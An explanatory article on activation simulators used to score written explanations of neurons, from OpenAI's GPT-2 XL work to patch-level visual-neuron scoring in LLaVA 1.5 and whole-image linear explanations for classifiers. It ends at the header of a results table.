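# Activation simulators for scoring explanations of visual neurons in vision-language models

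## What is a neuron explanation, and how can prediction test it?

A neuron explanation is a short written description of a neuron, which is one unit of a neural network. An activation simulator is a model that uses only this explanation to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to a new input. Researchers use simulators to check explanations written by other AI models. If an explanation is right, the predictions should match the neuron's actual responses. The method began in 2023 with text-only models and has since spread to vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and reply in text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about a photograph.

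Researchers automate this work because vision-language models have too many neurons for people to examine one by one. Even a model of modest size has several hundred thousand. Training determines what each neuron responds to, without anyone choosing it, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

### From image to visual tokens

LLaVA 1.5, an open model from 2023, is small and old by present standards, but its design is simple and the main study of visual neurons examines it. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes its three parts: an image encoder from the CLIP family, a language model named Vicuna, and a small two-layer network that connects them.

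The encoder divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid of square patches, each 14 pixels wide, and outputs one vector (a list of numbers) per patch. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), a paper on discarding surplus patch tokens, reports the resulting total of 576 for this model. The connecting network then converts each patch vector into a vector of the same length as those the language model uses for words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes how the original LLaVA did this with a single matrix multiplication, which already produced "visual tokens", vectors that each represent one image patch in the format the language model uses for words.

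The language model also turns the text prompt into vectors. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The visual tokens go in front of the text tokens, according to the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), and the language model then applies the same computations to the whole sequence. Later models follow the same plan with more tokens. LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA 1.5, can use up to 2,880 visual tokens per image in the configuration that *Don't Ask the LLM* tested.

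### Neurons and activation maps

The language model is a transformer, a stack of near-identical blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward layer, which works on every token separately. A feed-forward neuron is one unit in that second layer. It takes the vector $x_t$ of token $t$, forms a weighted sum of its entries, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function $f$:

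$$a(t) = f(w \cdot x_t)$$

The neuron's weights $w$ are the same for every token, and the output $a(t)$ is its activation on token $t$. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5, which has 32 blocks of 11,008 such neurons, or 352,256 in all.

The neuron outputs one number per token, and 576 of the tokens stand for image patches in a known order. Arranging these 576 activations on the 24 × 24 grid gives a coarse map of where in the image the neuron fires. Xu and colleagues display this map by covering the photograph with a layer that becomes more transparent as the activation rises. For one of their neurons, a desk lamp shows through. They call a neuron a visual neuron if it responds strongly to visual tokens and hardly at all to text tokens.

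The map shows where the neuron fires, but it doesn't prove that those pixels alone made it fire. Attention layers in both the image encoder and the language model mix information between patches before the neuron computes its sum, so the vector at the lamp's position may also carry information about the desk or the room.

### Why a plausible explanation is not enough

The explainer (the model or person writing the explanation) usually looks at a few top-activating images, the ones in a dataset on which the neuron fires most strongly. But many descriptions will fit so few images.

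Xu and colleagues ran into this when they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to explain a visual neuron from five photographs of indoor scenes. Given the plain photographs, GPT-4o wrote "things related to indoor settings or rooms". Given the same photographs with the activation map laid over them, it wrote "things related to lamps". Both descriptions are true of all five photographs. The map rules out the broader one, but it would not rule out others, such as bright objects or things that stand on tables. Only more pictures could distinguish those from lamps.

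Text has the same problem. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 the same top-activating excerpts for a neuron in layer 42 of GPT-2 XL, a text-only language model, in five different layouts, and got five different explanations. The researchers then rated the explanations on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which layout had produced each one. An explanation about phrases implying successful achievement received 4.6, one about verbs followed by adverbs or prepositions received 3.6, and one about phrases that express a judgement received 4.8. Explanations based on grammar and on meaning make quite different claims about the neuron, yet neither looked absurd to a careful reader who could see the excerpts.

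Some neurons are harder to explain because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Xu and colleagues show a visual neuron whose top images are split between people and brackets. If the five images given to the explainer contain only people, the explanation will sound plausible but leave out the brackets. Top-activating images also don't show which inputs activate the neuron weakly, or which inputs should activate it according to a plausible explanation but don't.

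### Explain, simulate, score

Automatic descriptions of neurons began in image models, with work that *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) traces back to 2017. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, later added the test by simulation, which grades a description by how well another model can use it to predict the neuron's activations. The procedure has three roles, which the class notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) distinguish clearly. The subject is the model under study, here GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The explainer writes the explanation, and the simulator uses it to predict activations. GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator, in separate prompts.

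According to Lee and colleagues, OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each from the model's training data and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, OpenAI gave GPT-4 the five excerpts containing the highest single activations, with each token listed next to its activation. GPT-4 replied with a short phrase as the explanation. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the OpenAI data, reports that showing more text hardly raised the scores and that including weaker activations lowered them.

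In the simulation step, GPT-4 received the explanation and the tokens of an excerpt, but not the activations, and rated each token from 0 (inactive) to 10 (the neuron's maximum). The prediction for a token was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gave to each. This allows values such as 3.7 and preserves some of the simulator's uncertainty. When Lee and colleagues later wanted to repeat the procedure, OpenAI's interface did not expose these token probabilities for GPT-4, so they had to use the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as their simulator.

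*Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, gives an example of a successful prediction. GPT-4 explained a neuron in the fifth layer of GPT-2 as responding to citations. The survey compares the neuron's real and simulated activations on a passage ending in a reference to the Testament of Moses, and treats their agreement as confirmation of the explanation.

For scoring, OpenAI used excerpts that the explainer had not seen. There were ten per neuron, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, report: five with top activations and five drawn at random, a mixture that goes by the name of top-and-random sampling. With 64 tokens in each, that gives 640 pairs of numbers, a real activation and a predicted one. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation coefficient over all the pairs pooled together. Let $u_i$ be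 the $i$-th real activation minus the mean of all the real activations, and $v_i$ the $i$-th prediction minus the mean of all the predictions. Over $n$ pairs the score is then

$$r = \frac{u_1 v_1 + \dots + u_n v_n}{\sqrt{(u_1^2 + \dots + u_n^2)(v_1^2 + \dots + v_n^2)}}$$

Each term in the numerator is positive when the predicted and real activations are both above or both below their averages, and negative when one is above and the other below. The denominator keeps the score between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. A score of −1 means a perfect inverse relation, with the highest predictions where the real activations are lowest.

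Suppose, as an invented example, that a neuron's real activations on six patches are 0, 0, 1, 0, 8 and 9, and the last two patches contain a lamp. Given the explanation "lamps", a simulator predicts 10 on those two patches and 0 elsewhere, and scores 0.99. Given the looser explanation "furniture", it might also predict 10 on the first two patches, which show a sofa, and the score would drop to 0.45. If it predicts 0 on the lamp and 10 everywhere else, it scores −0.99. If the explanation is "indoor rooms" and the whole picture shows a room, a simulator that applies it literally predicts 10 on all six patches. Because these predictions don't vary, the formula's denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

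### What GPT-4 achieved on GPT-2

OpenAI published explanations and scores for all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL (48 layers of 6,400) and reported that the vast majority scored poorly. It found over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, and took this to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanation covers most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. It described most of these neurons as not very interesting. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons scoring at least 0.8, or 0.6% of the total.

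Typical scores were far lower. Atkinson and Feucht reported an average of 0.147 in layer 10, and scores tended to fall in deeper layers. Chen recomputed the score for 400 neurons from the published files and found a mean of 0.160. Lee and colleagues got 0.121 on neurons drawn at random from every layer, using GPT-4 as the explainer and their weaker simulator. The samples and simulators differ, so the small gaps between these figures mean little, but all of them are much closer to 0 (no relation) than to 1 (a perfect relation).

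OpenAI raised scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and then revise its explanation in light of the neuron's activations on them. More capable explainers did better on average, though GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those of human writers. Lee and colleagues changed the prompt's layout, replacing the long list of tokens and numbers with the plain excerpt and a list of the strongly activating tokens. This raised the average score of GPT-3.5, a weaker explainer, from 0.096 to 0.125 on random neurons. With GPT-4 as explainer, the difference between layouts was not statistically significant.

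The largest gain came from explaining directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, instead of single neurons. OpenAI's team searched layer 10 for directions and adjusted each one to fit its own explanation better. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. Part of that gain is expected because the search optimised the same score used to evaluate the directions. The gain still suggests that many single neurons scored badly because they are polysemantic and no short phrase would have been correct.

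These results date from 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model, and they are not an upper bound on how well an explainer or simulator could do today. Researchers have since applied the procedure to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, still call it the standard pipeline. Xu and colleagues applied it to LLaVA 1.5, where the simulator has to predict activations for image patches.

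For both text and images, a simulation score concerns only what a neuron responds to. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might help the model capitalise the next word or might keep count of sentences. The explanation and its score would be the same in either case. To test whether the model uses the neuron at all, researchers use neuron ablation, replacing the neuron's activation with zero or with its mean and measuring how the model's output changes. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a model encodes from information that it uses, and a neuron with an excellent explanation may hold information that the model encodes but does not use.

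## How is a visual neuron's activation predicted patch by patch?

OpenAI's simulator for GPT-2 XL read a passage and predicted an activation for each token. Similarly, a simulator for a visual neuron takes a phrase such as "lamps" and a new photograph, and predicts an activation for each visual token. In LLaVA 1.5, that means 576 predictions per image, one for each patch.

Xu and colleagues built such a simulator in 2025. GPT-4o writes the explanation, then a segmentation model, which traces the outlines of objects in images, marks the part of a new photograph that fits it. The simulation score is the correlation between the marked area and the neuron's real activations. The average scores for visual neurons were low in both vision-language models they tested, at 0.160 in LLaVA 1.5 and 0.148 in InternVL 2.5. Interpreting these averages requires knowing which neurons, images and predictions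 went into them.

### The images and the neurons

Xu and colleagues started with 23,000 image-text pairs from LLaVA 1.5's training data. Each pair consists of a photograph from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and a detailed description. They ran LLaVA 1.5 on each pair and recorded the activation of every feed-forward neuron on every visual and text token. They did the same with the 8-billion-parameter InternVL 2.5, which has 458,752 such neurons in 32 blocks of 14,336. For each neuron, they kept the 50 pairs with the highest activations.

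COCO is a collection of everyday scenes, which limits what it can reveal about a neuron. If a neuron responds most to X-rays or handwriting, its top-activating images in COCO will only be the closest available matches, and GPT-4o will base its explanation on those. LLaVA 1.5 was also trained on these photographs, so the held-out images are new only to the explainer.

In LLaVA's language model, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The description comes after the image, so it does not affect the patch activations that the visual simulator must predict. It is therefore reasonable to give the simulator only the image and the explanation.

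Xu and colleagues then rescaled each neuron's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, setting negative values to 0 and the neuron's maximum to 10. If a neuron's highest activation is 4.0, an activation of 2.0 becomes 5. Because each neuron has its own scale, a 10 for one neuron may be a weaker activation than a 3 for another. Using separate scales hardly affects the simulation score, because multiplying all of a neuron's activations by the same number leaves a correlation unchanged. It matters more for deciding which neurons are visual, because that decision uses fixed thresholds.

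### Sorting neurons into types

To classify a neuron, Xu and colleagues go through its 50 top pairs one at a time and count strongly activated tokens. A pair is visual-activated if more than 4 of its visual tokens have an activation above 2, and text-activated if more than 2 of its text tokens have an activation above 3. These two tests classify the pair as visual, text, multi-modal (both) or unknown (neither).

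The neuron then gets four numbers, $p_v$, $p_t$, $p_m$ and $p_u$, which are the shares of its 50 pairs in each class. If 42 of the pairs are visual, 3 are multi-modal and 5 are unknown, then $p_v$ is 0.84, $p_t$ is 0, $p_m$ is 0.06 and $p_u$ is 0.10. Xu and colleagues call these numbers the probabilities that the neuron belongs to each type, and they treat a neuron as a clearer example of a type the closer that type's probability is to 1. The table gives the rule for classifying a single pair, followed by the share of each model's neurons for which more than 80% of the top pairs fall into the same class.

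| Type | Visual-activated | Text-activated | Share of neurons, LLaVA 1.5 | Share of neurons, InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | yes | no | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | no | yes | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multi-modal | yes | yes | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | no | no | 5.7% | 12.8% |

Visual neurons are a small minority by this measure, about 19,000 in LLaVA 1.5. Around 70% of the neurons in each model don't pass 80% for any type. Xu and colleagues also label every neuron by the type with its largest share, as "visual-prone", "text-prone" and so on. Under this rule, a neuron can be visual-prone with a visual share of only 0.4, as in their own example, where the other shares are 0.1 text, 0.3 multi-modal and 0.2 unknown. The preprint labels this example text-prone, apparently by mistake.

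Xu and colleagues chose the thresholds without justifying them or trying others. Five patches, less than 1% of the image, are enough to make a pair visual-activated. Two text tokens can have any activation without making the pair text-activated, so a visual neuron may still respond strongly to a word or two.

Xu and colleagues describe neurons of the unknown type as responding weakly to both kinds of token. But their illustrations suggest that the thresholds apply to the rescaled activations, in which every neuron reaches 10 somewhere. If so, a neuron that fires on very few tokens at a time would count as unknown, however strongly it fires. For example, a neuron that detects a small detail covering three patches would be excluded from the visual neurons.

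Some individual neurons show a much clearer pattern than neurons in general. In the image that Xu and colleagues display, one visual neuron in layer 27 has a maximum activation of 8 on visual tokens and 0 on text tokens. Multi-modal neurons often respond to the same concept in images and text, such as patches showing doughnuts and the words for them. The match can be more abstract, as with a neuron that responds to patches showing zebras and to words such as "walking", "running" and "standing", which describe what the animals are doing.

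In both models, the clearest visual and text neurons are common in the early and middle layers and rare in the late ones, while multi-modal neurons are most common in the late layers. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers process images and text separately and the later layers combine them. They also suggest that InternVL 2.5 has more visual neurons because its developers put more emphasis on visual input, including video and sets of images. That explanation is a guess, because the comparison covers only two models, which differ in many other ways.

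### How GPT-4o writes the explanation

OpenAI could show GPT-4 a list of words with an activation next to each, but an image has no such list. GPT-4o is a closed model that divides images in its own way, so it cannot process LLaVA's visual tokens.

Xu and colleagues first tried to make an image more like text. They used VQ-GAN, a network that compresses an image into a grid of numbered codes from a fixed set, and gave GPT-4o the code numbers together with the activations. This failed because GPT-4o would have had to work out from the prompt what each code number stands for, which would have taken far more examples than the prompt could hold.

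They then use the transparency maps described earlier to show the activations in the image, so GPT-4o sees the parts where the neuron fires and little else. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, a 2025 paper on sparse-autoencoder features in a vision-language model, describes a similar solution. Its explainer, the open model LLaVA-OV-72B, receives the top images with the areas that most activate the feature and looks for what they have in common.

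The prompt for GPT-4o has three parts. In the first, GPT-4o is told that each neuron looks for some particular thing and that it should summarize this in one sentence. The second part contains eight worked examples, each with its finished explanation. The third contains five pairs for the neuron in question and a sentence for GPT-4o to complete, which begins "the main thing this neuron does is find". The five pairs consist only of the partly covered images for a visual neuron, words with activations for a text neuron, and both for a multi-modal neuron.

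Covering the images can change an explanation completely, as with the lamp neuron. In a second example, GPT-4o saw five plain photographs and wrote that the neuron was "related to food and dining". When it saw where the neuron fired, it wrote "people holding or interacting with objects". Xu and colleagues show these two neurons but give no scores for them, so the size of the improvement across many neurons is unknown.

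The explanations also repeat some of the prompt's wording. Xu and colleagues show a visual neuron in layer 16 whose explanation is "words related to roads, pathways, or walkways", even though a visual neuron by definition hardly responds to words. One of the prompt's worked examples describes a neuron that detects "words related to suits and ties", and GPT-4o seems to have copied the pattern. A person would overlook this mistake, but the simulator has to find what the explanation describes in a photograph.

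### From a phrase to a mask

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also failed as a visual simulator because it could recognise what was in an image but could not reliably identify which patches each object occupied. They judged other vision-language models of the time to be poor at this too, so they used Grounded SAM 2, which combines two models. The first draws a box around each thing in an image that matches a phrase, and the second outlines the object inside each box.

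The result is a mask, a map of which pixels belong to the named object. The simulator predicts an activation of 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it. For the explanation "concept related to lamps", Grounded SAM 2 outlines the desk lamp, so the predicted activation is 1 on the lamp and 0 on the desk, the wall and the window.

In their preprint, Xu and colleagues do not specify how they convert a mask, which consists of pixels, into predictions for patches, which is where the real activations are measured. Each patch in LLaVA 1.5 covers 196 pixels, so the edge of a lamp will cut through many patches. One could count a patch as inside the mask if the mask covers any of it, count it only if the mask covers more than half, or weight it by the fraction covered. The choice makes little difference for a large object, but it could noticeably change the score for one only two or three patches wide.

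OpenAI's simulator could make graded predictions, but the mask allows only two values. Producing the mask also involves no reasoning about what a neuron might do. If an explanation describes a situation, such as people resting, the segmentation model has to treat it as the name of something visible.

### Text neurons and multi-modal neurons

For text neurons, Xu and colleagues stay close to OpenAI's method. GPT-4o receives the explanation, eight worked examples and a new description in which the activation of each token is "unknown", and replaces every "unknown" with a whole number from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between these numbers and the real activations over the text tokens. This score excludes visual tokens, to which a text neuron barely responds, and the score for a visual neuron likewise excludes text tokens.

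A multi-modal neuron's score is the average of two correlations, one over the visual tokens and one over the text tokens. A neuron whose predictions are fairly good for text (0.6) but worthless for images (0) scores 0.3. The preprint gives only the average, so readers can't tell whether the explanations of multi-modal neurons fit the images or the text better.

The text half of that average has another problem. According to the appendix, GPT-4o receives only the text of the pair it is being tested on. But the prompt printed in the same appendix also includes the partly covered image for that pair, and judging by the caption, Xu and colleagues left this image out only for text neurons. If GPT-4o did receive the image, the image showed it where in the photograph the neuron actually fired. For a neuron that responds to doughnuts in both images and text, that would reveal much of the answer,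 and the score would be too high. Scores for visual neurons are not affected, because Grounded SAM 2 receives the original photograph.

### A worked example with eight patches

The correlation takes a simple form when the predictions are only 0 and 1. Suppose that an image has $n$ patches and the mask covers $k$ of them. As before, let $u_i$ be the real activation on patch $i$ minus the mean activation. Because the $u_i$ add up to zero over the whole image, the numerator of the Pearson formula reduces to the sum of the $u_i$ inside the mask. The squared deviations of the predictions add up to $k(n-k)/n$. The score is therefore

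$$r = \frac{\text{sum of } u_i \text{ inside the mask}}{\sqrt{(u_1^2 + \dots + u_n^2) \cdot k(n-k)/n}}$$

In an invented example, an image has eight patches in a row, and a neuron's real activations on them are 0, 0, 1, 6, 9, 7, 0 and 1. A train occupies patches 4 to 6. The mean activation is 3, so the deviations are −3, −3, −2, 3, 6, 4, −3 and −2, and their squares add up to 96.

If the explanation is "trains" and the mask covers patches 4 to 6, the deviations inside it add up to 13. With $k = 3$, the denominator is the square root of 96 × 15/8, or 13.42, and the score is 0.97. Other explanations lead to other masks:

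| Explanation | Patches in the mask | Sum of deviations inside | Denominator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trains" | 4–6 | 13 | 13.42 | 0.97 |
| "train windows" | 5 | 6 | 9.17 | 0.65 |
| "railway stations" | 3–8 | 6 | 12.00 | 0.50 |
| "trees" | 1–3 | −8 | 13.42 | −0.60 |

The mask for "trains" falls short of a perfect score only because it predicts the same value for patches with activations of 6, 9 and 7. The mask for "railway stations" includes the whole train and three patches on which the neuron barely activates, which halves the score. The mask for "train windows" leaves out two active patches. The mask for "trees" covers only patches with below-average activation, so its score is negative.

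The same formula can also be written with averages. Let $q$ be the share of the image that the mask covers, $m_{in}$ and $m_{out}$ the neuron's mean activation inside and outside the mask, and $s$ the standard deviation of its activations over the image. Then

$$r = \frac{m_{in} - m_{out}}{s}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

So the visual simulation score measures how much more strongly the neuron fires inside the outlined object than elsewhere, adjusted for the object's size.

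The score is undefined if the mask covers the whole image or none of it, because the prediction is then constant. The mask is empty whenever Grounded SAM 2 finds nothing in the photograph that fits the explanation. Xu and colleagues don't explain what they did in such cases.

Empty masks matter because they are most likely when an explanation is wrong or incomplete. If GPT-4o explains the polysemantic neuron that responds to both people and brackets as a neuron for people, a top-activating image that shows only a bracket will produce an empty mask. That image is evidence against the explanation. If the researchers drop it because its score is undefined, the neuron's average will come only from the images on which the explanation works. For example, if four test images score 0.5 each and a fifth has an empty mask, the neuron scores 0.5 without the fifth image and 0.4 if that image counts as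 0.

The effect of an empty mask also depends on how Xu and colleagues combine a neuron's test images. They might calculate a correlation for each image and average the results, or pool the patches from all the images and calculate one correlation, as OpenAI did with its excerpts. With pooling, an empty mask is harmless because it only adds a few hundred predictions of 0. The preprint gives a separate score for each image it shows, which suggests that they averaged, but they don't say so.

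### The scores

For the main results, Xu and colleagues randomly chose 800 neurons of each type from those with a high share for that type. GPT-4o explained each neuron using five of its top-activating pairs. For comparison, they had GPT-4o write explanations from five pairs drawn at random from the full 23,000, and tested both versions on the same kind of images. The table shows the mean scores.

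| Neuron type | LLaVA 1.5, top pairs | LLaVA 1.5, random pairs | InternVL 2.5, top pairs | InternVL 2.5, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.194 | 0.104 |
| Multi-modal | 0.235 | 0.175 | 0.185 | 0.154 |

A score of 0.160 means the neuron fires only slightly more inside the mask than outside it. If the mask covers a fifth of the image, the difference is 0.4 standard deviations by the second formula. In a typical photograph, the neuron's real activations on the object named in the explanation would therefore overlap heavily with those on the rest of the image.

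The mean of 0.160 for visual neurons matches the one that Chen recomputed for neurons in GPT-2 XL only by coincidence, since the two experiments used different kinds of model, simulator and test input. Visual neurons might score lower than the 0.240 for text neurons because GPT-4o's explanations of them are worse or because their simulator is weaker. GPT-4o predicted the text activations on a scale of 0 to 10, while Grounded SAM 2 could only mark a region.

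These means describe only neurons with a clear type, which are a minority in both models. A neuron that responds to images in half of its top pairs and to both images and text in the rest was unlikely to be among the 800. Lee and colleagues calculated a score for neurons chosen at random from all of GPT-2 XL, but there is no equivalent score for LLaVA 1.5.

The scores also come from the March 2025 preprint. ACM Multimedia, a research conference, accepted the paper that year, and Xu and colleagues revised it again in September, so the numbers in the conference version may differ.

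The images that Xu and colleagues chose as illustrations give a much better impression than the means. For visual neurons in LLaVA 1.5 they show eight simulations, two for each of four neurons:

| Layer and neuron | Explanation by GPT-4o | Scores on two images |
|---|---|---|
| 0, neuron 6098 | "the presence of a train or train-related elements" | 0.74 and 0.67 |
| 2, neuron 8997 | "scenes depicting groups of people gathered together" | 0.66 and 0.62 |
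| 16, neuron 4347 | "words related to roads, pathways, or walkways" | 0.60 and 0.51 |
| 3, neuron 8142 | "references to food, particularly cakes and desserts" | 0.44 and 0.31 |

The lowest of these scores, 0.31 for an image of food, is nearly twice the mean for visual neurons. The eight scores average 0.57. If a quarter of the 800 visual neurons did that well, the rest would average about 0.02. Xu and colleagues conclude from such examples that the predictions agree with the real activations and that the explanations are reliable. That may be right for these four neurons, but it poorly describes a set of neurons with a mean score of 0.160. Without a histogram or a standard deviation, readers can't tell how many neurons resemble the illustrated ones.

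The examples show that the method can work. The activations of the neuron for trains follow the outline of a train quite closely, even though the neuron is in layer 0, the first block of the language model. The image encoder processes the visual tokens before they reach the language model, so it may already have done most of the processing needed to recognise a train.

### How the held-out images were chosen

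Xu and colleagues ranked each neuron's pairs by activation. When they had GPT-4o write an explanation from top pairs, they gave it those ranked 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, then tested the explanation on those ranked 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19. Alternating the ranks keeps the two groups similar in activation, and no image appears in both. An explanation that fits the first five photographs only by accident will often fail on the other five.

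The held-out images are all top-activating images, drawn from the top 20 out of 23,000, or the top 0.1%. OpenAI included random excerpts, on which most neurons are inactive most of the time, but the test for visual neurons includes no random images. Suppose a neuron responds only to lamps that are switched on. Photographs of unlit lamps would expose the mistake in the explanation "lamps", because the simulator would predict activation where there is none. Such photographs are unlikely to be among the neuron's top 20, so the explanation could still score well. The test is stricter within each image, since a mask that spreads onto inactive patches lowers the score. It therefore measures how well an explanation predicts where the neuron fires in a strongly activating photograph, but not whether it predicts which photographs will activate the neuron.

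The comparison with random pairs raises a more basic doubt. When GPT-4o writes explanations from random pairs instead of top pairs, the score for visual neurons in LLaVA 1.5 falls by only 0.02, from 0.160 to 0.140, and in InternVL 2.5 it falls by slightly less. These explanations ought to be much worse, because a random photograph usually activates a given neuron only weakly, so GPT-4o sees five images that are mostly covered. The score for text neurons in LLaVA 1.5 does drop a lot, from 0.240 to 0.149. Xu and colleagues take the differences as support for writing explanations from top pairs. They pay less attention to how visual neurons keep almost nine tenths of their score when GPT-4o has seen hardly any of what activates them.

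The difference of 0.02 is small but may well be real, though the preprint has no error bars to confirm it. If the standard deviation of scores across neurons were 0.2, which is only a guess, each mean over 800 neurons would have a standard error of about 0.007. The difference between two independent means would then have a standard error of about 0.01, half the observed difference. The difference also has the same direction in both models.

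This could have at least two causes. Weak activations in a random photograph may fall on the same sort of object as strong ones, in which case GPT-4o could still find a roughly correct explanation. Or the explanation may matter little, because many COCO photographs have an obvious main subject that Grounded SAM 2 would outline even from a vague phrase such as "people" or "objects". If visual neurons tend to fire more on the main subject than on the background, almost any mask of that subject would earn a small positive score.

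A shuffled-explanation baseline would help to show whether most of the 0.160 mean score comes from what GPT-4o found out about each neuron or from the habit of outlining the main subject. The researchers would give each neuron an explanation written for a different neuron, run the same simulator on the same images and recalculate the mean. A mean close to 0 would point to GPT-4o's findings, while a mean of 0.12 or 0.13 would point to the outlining habit. Xu and colleagues report no such baseline, so we can't tell how much of the average score comes from the explanations.

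## Can activations be predicted for whole images instead?

Xu and colleagues tested where a visual neuron fires within photographs that activate it strongly, but not which photographs activate it. A simulator can test this by predicting one number for each image. Oikarinen and Weng built such a simulator in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) for image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes and, unlike vision-language models, produce no text.

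Many neurons in a classifier output a number for each position in the image. Oikarinen and Weng average these numbers, so each neuron has one activation per image. In the last block of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, averaging loses nothing the network uses later, because the network takes the same average before classifying the image. In earlier layers, averaging discards information about position that the network still uses.

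### From a concept to a predicted activation

The simulator relies on SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. SigLIP has two encoders: one turns an image $x$ into a vector $E_I(x)$, and the other turns a phrase $c$ into a vector $E_T(c)$ of the same length. The better the phrase fits the image, the higher the dot product of the two vectors. Oikarinen and Weng convert this similarity into an estimated probability that the concept is present:

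$$P(c \mid x) = \sigma\big(a \, (E_T(c) \cdot E_I(x)) + a b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The parameter $b$ sets the threshold, since a similarity of $-b$ gives a probability of 0.5. The parameter $a$ sets how steeply the probability rises around that threshold.

To find $a$ and $b$, Oikarinen and Weng used labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They added broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so that a photograph labelled "beagle" is also labelled "dog" and "animal". They chose the one pair of values, shared by all concepts, that brings SigLIP's probabilities closest to the labels.

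The simulator uses SigLIP rather than the older CLIP because SigLIP learns to judge each pairing of image and caption separately. In CLIP's training, raising the probability of one caption for an image lowers the probability of the others. A photograph can show both a dog and snow, and the simulator should be able to give both a high probability.

The explanation itself can be a list of concepts with weights, which Oikarinen and Weng call a linear explanation. If concept $c_i$ has weight $w_i$, the predicted activation is

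$$s(x) = w_1 P(c_1 \mid x) + \dots + w_m P(c_m \mid x)$$

An ordinary explanation, such as "lamps", counts as a list of one concept with a weight of 1.

A weighted list suits neurons that respond strongly to one thing and weakly to another. One neuron in the last block of ResNet-50 fires most strongly on snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and more weakly on dogs. Explainers that use only its top-activating images produce descriptions that mention snow but not dogs.

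In an invented example, a neuron of this kind has the explanation 3 × "snowmobile" + 1 × "dog", with $a$ = 100 and $b$ = −0.1. A similarity of 0.12 then gives a probability of $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, a similarity of 0.10 gives 0.50, and a similarity of 0.06 gives 0.02.

| Photograph | P(snowmobile) | P(dog) | Predicted activation | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowmobile on a slope | 0.88 | 0.02 | 2.66 | 2.4 |
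| Dog on a sofa | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.2 |
| Dogs beside a half-hidden snowmobile | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2.38 | 2.8 |
| Empty kitchen | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.97. If the explanation is only "snowmobile", the score falls to 0.81, partly because the simulator then predicts no more activity for the dog on the sofa than for the empty kitchen.

In practice an algorithm writes the list. It first records how strongly each candidate concept is present in each training image, then fits weights that predict the neuron's activation, pushing most of the weights to zero. It builds the final list by adding concepts one at a time from those with the largest remaining weights. It stops when another concept would raise the correlation on a separate set of images by less than 0.02, or when the list reaches ten concepts. This takes about 4 seconds per neuron.

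### Why the test can use 10,000 images

SigLIP processes images and text separately, so researchers can compute the vector for each image once and store it. To test a new explanation, they only need to encode the few concepts it contains and take the dot product of each with every stored vector. OpenAI's simulator had to process each excerpt again for every new explanation, and Grounded SAM 2 has to search each photograph again for every new phrase.

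Oikarinen and Weng could therefore test every explanation on 10,000 photographs, a fifth of ImageNet's validation set. OpenAI used ten excerpts per neuron, and Xu and colleagues used five photographs. The 10,000 photographs are also a random sample, so an explanation must account for the many images on which the neuron activates weakly or not at all, as well as the images that activate it most strongly.

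Oikarinen and Weng switched off the neurons of ResNet-50 one at a time and found that the 100 images with the highest activations, out of 50,000, accounted for only about 1.5% of a neuron's total effect on the classifier's predictions. An explanation that fits only those images therefore leaves out most of that effect.

### Scores for image classifiers

Oikarinen and Weng compared linear explanations with three older methods that give each neuron a single description. Network Dissection (2017) picks the concept whose labelled outlines best overlap the areas where the neuron is most active. MILAN (2022), a captioning network trained on human descriptions, describes what the neuron's 15 top-activating images have in common. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP to pick the word from a list that best matches the neuron's 100 top-activating images.

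The linear explanations come in two versions. One takes its concepts from the dataset's labels. The other has 8,438 candidate concepts, mostly common nouns, and uses a SigLIP model other than the simulator to estimate which are present. The table shows mean simulation scores for the layer just before each classifier's output.

| Classifier (training data) | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear, labels | Linear, SigLIP |
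|---|---|---|---|---|---|
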